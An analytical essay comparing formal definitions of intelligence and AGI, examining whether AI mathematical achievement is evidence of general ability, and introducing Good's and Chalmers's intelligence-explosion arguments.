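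### Scoring a machine on ten human abilities

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do use that literature in *A Definition of AGI*, where they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

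| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Unlike an IQ, this score doesn't depend on how many people or machines did better. It can also show that a machine lacks an ability that nearly everyone has, such as storing new memories.

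The mathematics tests cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, at 2 points each. GPT-5 already had all 10 points, so a later system that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher. This limit is reasonable for a definition of a well-educated adult, but it prevents the score from measuring exceptional mathematical ability. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which a college degree does not guarantee.

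They admit that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A machine could score 90 points with no long-term memory, which would be a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares models under different ways of combining the ten scores. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric average (the tenth root of the ten scores' product) is zero because one of the scores is zero.

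People also disagree about whether workarounds should count. For example, a model given the transcript of yesterday's conversation can answer as if it remembered it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this an inefficient substitute that hides the missing ability and fails on work lasting days or weeks. Someone who cared only about results would deduct points only when the workaround failed.

### Reward in every computable environment

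Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results alone. After surveying definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward.

In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

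Their formula turns the definition into a number:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate, including random ones, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on average. It lies between 0 and 1.
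- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The program has to run on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about one millionth.
- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

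There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58, which an intelligence test would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights do need a further argument, because preferring simple explanations doesn't obviously make success in simple environments more important.

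Under this definition, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low. It did superbly in one fairly complex environment but could not exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. A simple program that remembers which actions brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score, but they suspect the score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

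Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. A tester could sample environments and estimate their complexity, much as a psychologist samples tasks.

### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and chess. Agent A earns 0.9 in the coin game and 0 in chess. Agent B earns 0.2 in the coin game and 1 in chess. On one reference machine, the coin game takes 3 bits to specify and chess takes 10. A scores 0.9/8 = 0.113, and B scores 0.2/8 + 1/1,024 = 0.026.

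Another reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so chess takes only 2 bits, but the coin game takes 9. Now A scores 0.9/512 = 0.002 and B scores 0.2/512 + 1/4 = 0.250, so B ranks far above A even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be when any reference machine is allowed. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They constructed another reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action means it never gets any reward, while any other first action earns full reward forever. AIXI scores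 close to zero on that machine. They also proved that any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, comes close to the highest score on some reference machine.

No sensible tester would choose these contrived machines, but ruling them out requires a standard for what counts as a natural reference machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard computer, but someone must still choose that computer. They conclude that the score is subjective. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so this criticism comes from one of the measure's inventors.

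### Two definitions based on efficiency

A person with a poor education may learn quickly but know little. Legg and Hutter's formula partly measures how quickly an agent learns, because an agent that takes longer to work out an environment usually misses rewards. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence solely as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

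Chess shows why Chollet treats people and machines differently. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things with the same ability. A chess program may play well without any such ability. He attributes the intelligence in its play to the researchers who wrote it.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes his measure in words as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. Suppose two learners reach the same standard at a new game in the same time. If one needs 5 practice games and the other 50,000, the first is far more efficient, unless it started with much more relevant knowledge.

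*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, identifies the reference class as ordinary people facing a new puzzle. It also warns that Chollet's own abstract-puzzle tests may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that. For example, if a retired judge learns slowly but gives excellent advice, most people would call her intelligent for what she can do now.

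In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon followed Eliezer Yudkowsky in defining intelligence as another ratio, optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is an agent's ability to steer events towards outcomes it prefers. Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If that share is 1 in 1,024, the agent has 10 bits of optimization power, because 2^10 is 1,024.

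Dividing optimization power by the resources used penalises brute force. A machine that guesses at random needs about 1,000 tries to achieve 10 bits of optimization and about a million to achieve 20, so doubling its optimization power takes about a thousand times as many tries.

Legg and Hutter exclude resource use from their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to defining intelligence entirely as the ratio of performance to resources, since a thermostat that does one small thing with almost no energy could then score higher than a mathematician. But to know whether a machine could do more with ten times the computing power, we have to know how much it uses now.

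### A theorem prover and a game player

Suppose a machine proves a famous theorem after 10,000 copies of it have worked for four days at a cost of $15 million, roughly the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. Suppose also that a woman takes five minutes to learn the rules of a board game she has never seen, then plays her first game sensibly. I will call the machine the prover and the woman the player. We know nothing else about either of them.

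Hendrycks and colleagues' score would use very little of this. Judging by the theorem, the prover might get the 10 points for mathematics, though a specialised system could fail the geometry questions. The player's feat is mainly evidence of on-the-spot reasoning, which is also worth 10 points. Inferring an unstated rule from feedback, perhaps the closest task to learning a game by trial and error, is worth only 1 point. If she is a typical well-educated adult, she probably scores higher than the prover, but that conclusion depends on the assumption about her, not on the game.

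Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the theorem and the game are two environments among infinitely many. If the game takes 1,000 bits to specify and the theorem 10,000, the game has 2^9,000 times as much weight, but a 20-bit coin game has far more weight than either. The two feats are therefore mainly evidence of how the prover and the player would do in simpler environments. If the prover is as specialised as Deep Blue, the player should rank higher, but if it is a general language model, we can't tell which would rank higher.

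Chollet's definition favours the player most clearly, because we saw her learn something and only saw the prover perform. But she may have played 200 similar games before, and the prover may have learned a new technique during those four days. The result also depends on when we start measuring. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which proposes a similar ratio based on energy use, points out that a trained system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero. This does not mean it has zero intelligence, so the paper separately measures what a system has already acquired.

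Applying Muehlhauser and Salamon's ratio to the prover and the player requires each one's optimization power and cost. If exactly one of the possible 100-symbol texts in a 50-symbol alphabet is a proof, finding it takes about 564 bits of optimization power, and the prover's text is much longer than that. If the player's result is among the best 1% of what random moves would achieve, she has shown about 7 bits, far fewer than the prover. But if her five minutes are worth $2, she achieves about 3.5 bits per dollar, and the prover, at $15 million, would need more than 50 million bits to match that.

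These figures are not reliable, because the number of bits depends on how you list the possible outcomes. The prover could write the same argument with more symbols and appear to have more power. The resources are just as uncertain. A brain uses about 20 watts, so five minutes of thought take less than 2 watt-hours, but 20 years of growing up take about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Counting those years would multiply the player's energy use by about two million, and it is unclear whether to count them, or the energy used to train the prover.

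| Definition | Who ranks higher | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | Neither | The prover has no place in the population, and the player hasn't taken a test |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably the player, if she is a typical well-educated adult | Most of the ten scores for both |
| Legg and Hutter | The player if the prover is specialised, otherwise unknown | Results in many simple environments, and an agreed reference machine |
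| Chollet | Probably the player | What each had learned before, and how fast the prover learns new skills |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | The player per dollar, on one rough count | A common way to count outcomes, and a rule about which resources to include |

The easiest missing fact to obtain is how well the prover learns the board game. A tester could invent 20 new games, give the prover and the player the same rules, and count how many times each has to play a game before it can beat a fixed opponent. If the prover learned as fast as the player, Chollet would still have to decide how much the prover's training should count against it. Giving the player the theorem to prove would be much less useful, because she would almost certainly fail, and so would nearly everyone else.

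### Three meanings of "exceptional"

"Exceptionally fast" can describe a speed that is rare among people, faster than any person's, or far above ours on an absolute scale. Usain Bolt was exceptional in the first sense when he ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, an average of about 38 kilometres per hour. A greyhound is exceptional in the second sense because it can outrun any person. An airliner is exceptional in the third because it flies at about 900 kilometres per hour, or 24 times Bolt's speed.

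Rarity is a poor measure of the size of a difference in ability. A fit amateur might run 100 metres in 12 seconds, so Usain Bolt is only about 25% faster, even though almost nobody can match him. Rarity also depends on how many people have tried. Few people can extract cube roots in their heads, but more could if schools taught it. If a machine is said to perform like a person with an IQ of 160, we can conclude at most that few people would do as well on the test it took.

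Calling a machine "better than every person" requires specifying the tasks and conditions. A pocket calculator is better than every person at long division, but people don't consider it exceptionally intelligent. The comparison must also specify whether the machine has to beat the best individual or the best team, which could change the result on a test as broad as FrontierMath. A machine that beats everyone may also do so by a tiny margin.

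An absolute scale, such as the one for speed, needs units. Some parts of mathematical work can be measured in units too. For example, one machine can produce twice as many correct proofs per month as another, or produce them at a tenth of the cost. But intelligence as a whole has no agreed unit, so "ten times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning.

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Their ten scores can't show whether a machine meets this definition, because each has a maximum of 10. Legg and Hutter's measure allows scores above the human level, but nobody knows a person's score. Even if somebody measured one, a machine's score might be double the person's with one reference machine and only slightly higher with another.

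### Whether a single scale is needed

Some psychologists divide intelligence into several parts, which supports Pat Hayes's objection to measuring it like sea level. Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, including musical and interpersonal intelligence, and J. P. Guilford's theory had 120 categories. Legg and Hutter report that critics thought measuring Guilford's categories in individuals was not feasible. Even a short list of abilities raises the question of how to weight them.

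Leike and Hutter give a stronger argument for this view. The weights don't matter when one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, but they proved that this never happens when the list includes every computable environment. For any two agents that behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, there is an environment that rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's. One agent can therefore be better than another regardless of the weights only on a restricted list of tasks, which somebody has to choose.

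The theorem limits comparisons of intelligence less than it seems to, because most of the environments it covers interest no one. An environment that rewards people for continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 is a poor reason to deny that one pupil is better at arithmetic than another. If everyone who cares about a comparison can agree on 50 tasks, one machine may well beat another on all of them.

A rough summary can also be useful when no such agreement exists. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests predict academic performance, though experts still disagree about whether they measure intelligence. Suppose test scores and later performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who picks the higher scorer of two random applicants will pick the better performer two times out of three, compared with one in two by chance. Choosing this way doesn't require a unit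 of intelligence or a theory of what g is.

This reply is convincing for people because psychologists have tested the predictions on them. It doesn't necessarily extend to machines, whose abilities may not be correlated in the same way. An average also predicts poorly for a profile unlike those it was tested on. GPT-5, for example, has a total of 57, with 10 out of 10 for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Someone who wants help with calculus can rely on the mathematics score, but someone who wants an assistant to remember last week's decisions needs to know about the zero, which the total doesn't show.

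## Whether mathematical skill is evidence of general intelligence

Nobody can test a person or a machine on every task, so performance on a new task has to be inferred from performance on earlier ones. Mathematics is a popular basis for this inference, and among people it is a fairly good one.

### What mathematics scores predict in people

In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children who took a reasoning test at 11 and national examinations at 16. Differences in g at 11 accounted for 58.6% of the variance (the spread of scores) in mathematics, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. The correlation between g and the mathematics result was therefore 0.77, the square root of 0.586. The link is partly circular because the reasoning test included questions about numbers, but it is strong for two tests taken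 five years apart.

Suppose the correlation of 0.77 also holds among the very best pupils, and both scores follow bell curves. A pupil who is 3 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, a level that about 1 in 741 reach, would on average be 0.77 × 3 = 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in g, which is an IQ of about 134. Her g would almost certainly be above average, but it would have only about a 1 in 7 chance of being as exceptional as her mathematical ability. So even in people, exceptional mathematical ability is evidence of high general ability, but usually not of equally exceptional general ability.

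The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Children of about 13 took the SAT, an American university admissions test for pupils several years older, and researchers then followed the high scorers into their careers. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) covers 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning in the 1970s. Some 40 years later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or very large companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. The whole group had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books and obtained 681 patents.

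These figures are far above those for the general population, and lawyers and executives use little advanced mathematics, so the test evidently identified more than skill at algebra. But more than 90% of the group held none of those three kinds of position. The study also can't show how much of the success came from mathematical ability, because children who reason well about numbers often also have good verbal skills and educated parents. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 talented children for more than 25 years. Those who did better on mathematical than verbal questions tended towards scientific and technical achievements, and those with the opposite pattern tended towards literary ones. A mathematics score was therefore evidence of a particular talent as well as a general one.

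### Why the link could fail in machines

The correlation between mathematical skill and general intelligence in people depends on facts that may not hold for machines. Everyone who does well in a mathematics examination has a human brain, and learned to talk, cross roads and notice when somebody was angry long before learning algebra. We could therefore safely assume that a person who had proved the Robbins conjecture could also read a newspaper. EQP, the program that proved it, had learned none of these things, so its proof does not justify the same assumption.

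Prior training also matters, and Chollet's definition of intelligence takes it into account. A high mathematics score after 3,000 hours of coaching is weaker evidence of a pupil's other abilities than the same score without a tutor, and an AI developer can provide much more practice than any parent can.

Large language models are harder to judge than EQP because developers train each one on text about almost everything. To find out whether the models' abilities are correlated, researchers have treated the models as if they were people taking a set of tests.

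### Common factors in the scores of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models and found three overlapping factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It notes that until recently there were too few capable models for this kind of analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the correlation between comprehension and reasoning as 0.51.

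Later analyses mostly found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that this factor accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and 10 tests, reports 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90% for 19 models and five tests, compared with the 40–60% typical of people.

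It would be wrong to conclude that machines have more general intelligence than people. The models come from different years, and later models are better at nearly everything. Imagine four models with these scores:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and planning is 0.95. But in each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at planning. Someone who relied on the overall correlation to choose between C and D for planning in 2025 would pick the worse one.

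*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests whether the common factor in models' scores merely reflects progress over time by comparing each model with the score expected from its release date. The common factor then accounts for 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so progress over time explains only a small part of it. The rest could arise because larger models tend to do better on all the tests, developers train on much the same text, and they all try to do well on the same famous tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* raises the possibility that the factor reflects achievement rather than intelligence. Similarly, a pupil who has studied hard gets good marks in every subject, but those marks don't show how quickly she would learn a new one.

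The five tests were also quite similar. Two covered mathematics, and the others covered programming, general knowledge and advanced science. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreements about how many factors there are to narrow sets of tests like these and to the changing population of models. A factor common to five written examinations may have little to do with practical tasks such as organising a conference.

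*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* then subtracts the common factor, and the remaining correlations average −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. When five tests count about equally, each model's remaining scores have to add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. The paper interprets the −0.24 as specialisation that the common factor had hidden, but the average is not evidence of specialisation.

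The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with writing short programs (0.53). The two mathematics tests ended up in different groups, so even "good at mathematics" may combine two separate abilities. With 19 models, this is only weak evidence.

### What a single index assumes

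Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This allows it to compare models from different years, even when the older tests have become too easy for the newer models. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index into an expected score. The usual formula for such a curve is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's index, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how steeply scores rise. If *D* is 140 and *a* is 0.2, models with an index of 130, 140 and 150 should score about 12%, 50% and 88%.

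Because the formula has only one number for each model, two models with the same index should have the same expected score on every test, and a model that overtakes another in mathematics should overtake it in everything else. Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, so using one number per model is a decent approximation. However, Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher between tests that cover many years of models, for the reason the four imaginary models illustrate.

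The exceptions include mathematics itself. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, smaller pattern of borderline significance. Models with more of it were good at carrying out tasks with tools but bad at vision and mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models. A later version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the pattern probably reflected how Anthropic was training its models at the time rather than a lasting limit.

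The size of a gain in the index is also partly a matter of convention, because Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ in this respect.

### Training on mathematics and testing on something else

Correlations can't show whether getting better at mathematics makes a model better at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first examined more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Because those models differed in size, training data and much else, the researchers also ran an experiment.

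Researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and getting a reward when the final answer was right. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
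|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores it gives average 51.0.)

The two trained copies were almost equally good at mathematics, but on the everyday tasks in the last row, one had lost more than half its score and the other had improved. To infer anything about a copy's performance on other tasks from its mathematics score, one would need to know how it had learned mathematics.

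The gains in the middle row are less impressive than they look because they depend heavily on the planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored above 65. On the other three tests, the original model averaged 36.6, the imitating copy 37.5 and the rewarded copy 46.2. The original model had not yet learned to answer questions as a chatbot does, so it may have scored low partly because its answers were in the wrong form. Practice at answering any kind of question might have fixed that. The researchers could check by rewarding a third copy for correct answers about history. If that copy improved as much at planning, the planning gains would not be due to the mathematics.

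This was also a small model by the standards of 2026. The leading developers train their models on many subjects together, which makes their results harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that scores for research mathematics, coding, vision and common sense all rose over the same 12 months. That could mean one ability was improving, or that the companies were working on all four.

### Why mathematics is an unusual test

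A machine that learns by trial and error needs feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. In mathematics, a program can compare the machine's answer with the correct one, or the proof checker Lean can verify its proof, so the machine can make millions of attempts without waiting for a person. A wedding planner might organise 30 weddings a year, and she learns from each only what she notices and what the couple tells her.

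Developers can also generate new mathematics problems easily. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt guessed that this was one reason models were better than he was at proving inequalities but weak in algebraic geometry, where there is much less material to practise on. By contrast, developers can't generate many realistic family disputes and know which solution would have worked in each.

Mathematicians can work without running experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places subjects on a scale from deductive to inductive and predicts that machines will take over the deductive ones first. Theoretical computer science is next to pure mathematics, and AI had already produced a series of major results there. Physics is further away because physicists need experiments to decide between theories. The article also mentions an OpenAI researcher who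 used 400 million tokens without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but this is weak evidence because no physicist has obtained one either.

Research mathematics shares some difficulties with other work. In July 2025, Litt listed obstacles that he thought kept AI from doing research mathematics well, including long tasks, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He also thought that many of them kept AI from doing other jobs (quoted in Willison, 2025).

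If he was right, progress in research mathematics is better evidence about some of these obstacles than about others. A machine's ability to keep a complicated argument consistent for days should also help with a long legal case. But Lean solves the problem of unclear rewards for mathematics, and law has no equivalent.

### The same question can test different things

Litt told Epoch AI that the same hard problem can test reasoning in a person but mostly knowledge in a model. A person usually doesn't know most of the relevant literature, so she may have to guess that some intermediate result is true and then prove it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has read the literature may already know the result. Litt thought that a person who did as well on FrontierMath as the models at the time would probably be a very successful researcher, although the models were not.

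FrontierMath's problems have ratings for the background knowledge they need, for execution (how long and fiddly the work is), and for creativity. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and execution, but its score didn't vary with the creativity rating. Other models showed the same pattern. The models may have found creativity easy, but it seems more likely that the problems rated as creative didn't require much creativity from a solver who knew so much.

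Litt also thinks mathematical ability is high-dimensional. He knows mathematicians he considers much better than himself who probably couldn't have proved his theorems in the time he took. He therefore doubted that a machine superb at some research problems would be superb at all of them.

Some of Litt's other views now look wrong. He predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem autonomously in the next ten years, which might still be right only if the Riemann proof doesn't count as autonomous. But his argument about knowledge still applies to that proof. Torres summarises a report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Very few people could learn all of that, so a person who used it all would have to be extraordinary, but Claude had read much of it before the work began.

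### The Riemann hypothesis as a canary

Yudkowsky responded to the proof by calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In a post that thezvi quotes, he said the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level isn't enriched enough for a weapon, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

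Kai Williams, reporting for Understanding AI, considers both the view that mathematical skill is evidence of general intelligence and the opposite view. The intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. In that case, machines could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Williams doesn't claim to know which view is right.

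Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further than Yudkowsky. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other areas. He thinks the hardest problems on the AIME, which OpenAI's o3 model mastered in December 2024, already required more intellectual ability than everyday engineering or business. In his view, researchers spent the next two years supplying what else AI needed. Now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, he expects the same to happen with the hardest work in nearly every field. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes him listing the remaining hurdles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

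Wang ranks all intellectual work on one scale of difficulty, but that scale is based on people, and machines don't acquire skills in the same order. His AIME example is some evidence for his view, because coding ability did follow. But he also says that researchers worked for two years to supply the rest, so the example shows that developers can add other skills to a machine that is good at mathematics, not that those skills come with mathematical ability.

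A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good warning sign only if the ability that produced the proof is also the dangerous one. Canaries worked for miners because the gas that killed the birds would also kill the miners. Choosing the Riemann hypothesis in advance doesn't show that it meets this condition, because no machine could do research mathematics at the time and so people couldn't test it.

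We can't tell from the proof alone how far machines' mathematical skill extends to other work. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the skill extends to every kind of work and that it stops at mathematics and code. If the proof had a 5% chance of appearing by the end of 2026 under either possibility, she should still think them equally likely after it appears. But she may well have to revise her view of how fast AI is progressing. thezvi reports that only a week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in 2035.

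### What would separate the views

Yudkowsky and Williams disagree less than the uranium and wedding examples suggest. Yudkowsky's claim covers only what one can definitely test, which excludes a wedding plan. The table shows what each view seems to predict about machines as good at mathematics as the one that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

| Task | Yudkowsky: skill spreads to anything with a sure test | Possibility raised by Williams: skill stays close to mathematics and code | Wang: other fields need less intelligence |
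|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster | Soon excellent | Soon excellent | Soon excellent |
| Finding a cheaper way to train an AI model | Soon excellent | Uncertain, because it needs experiments as well as code | Soon excellent |
| Choosing experiments to find a better battery material | Good if the results are clear | Little improvement | Good once it has the know-how and a laboratory |
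| Planning a wedding for 80 guests | No clear prediction | Poor | Good once it has the know-how |

Faster programs would be poor evidence because all three views predict them. AI research matters most to Yudkowsky. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating this research as it has already automated mathematics. Success at AI research would also fit all three views, since Williams himself notes that it resembles mathematical optimisation. Failure would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's and Wang's views. Success with the battery or the wedding would distinguish the three views better.

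A lack of good products would not by itself show that Williams's pessimistic possibility is right. In March 2025 Litt joked about a person who thinks that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple won't deliver a Siri based on a language model until 2027. Both predictions were nearly right, but Siri's delays are better evidence about Apple than about what language models can do.

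A developer could run a better test by repeating Huan's experiment with one of its best models. It would give one copy of the model a large amount of extra training in mathematics, and another copy the same amount of extra training in something unrelated to the tasks in the table. Both copies would then get the same tools and background information. For the wedding task, 100 couples would each choose between a plan from each copy, without knowing which copy wrote which. If the plans were equally good, there would be only about a 3% chance that 60 or more couples would choose the mathematical copy's plan.

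If the mathematical copy did better on everything, including weddings, Wang would be right that a general ability had improved. If it did better on program speed, AI training and batteries, but not on weddings, the result would support Yudkowsky's narrower claim. If it did better only on program speed, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be poor evidence that a machine could do most other jobs.

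## Putting the definitions into takeoff arguments

Even if skill at mathematics carries over to AI research, a rapid takeoff also requires the machines to produce better AI researchers, which must then produce better ones again, without each step becoming much harder than the last. People have argued about this loop since the 1960s, usually in terms of "intelligence".

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

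The classic version comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at every intellectual activity.
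2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps only because the definition includes designing machines. A system that proves every theorem it is given but does nothing else is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

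Step 4 also requires Good to assume that machine design can improve well beyond the human level and that cleverer designers can make those improvements. This is probably true, but it can be questioned. A machine might be better at design because it does in a week what human engineers do in a year, or does it at a tenth of the price. Neither would mean that its designs were better than any that humans could ever produce. In noughts and crosses, for example, a computer can choose its moves a million times faster than a child who has learned the game properly, but every game between them ends in a draw.

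### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the argument out so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three terms. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

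1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument's conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is more cautious than most predictions of a takeoff. All three premises are also conditional on nothing stopping intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A nuclear war, a law or a lack of interest might stop them.

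For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that we will eventually be able to imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that somebody will build AI by an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Some other methods aren't extendible. Sexual reproduction creates intelligent people, but doing it better doesn't create more intelligent ones, and beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent either.

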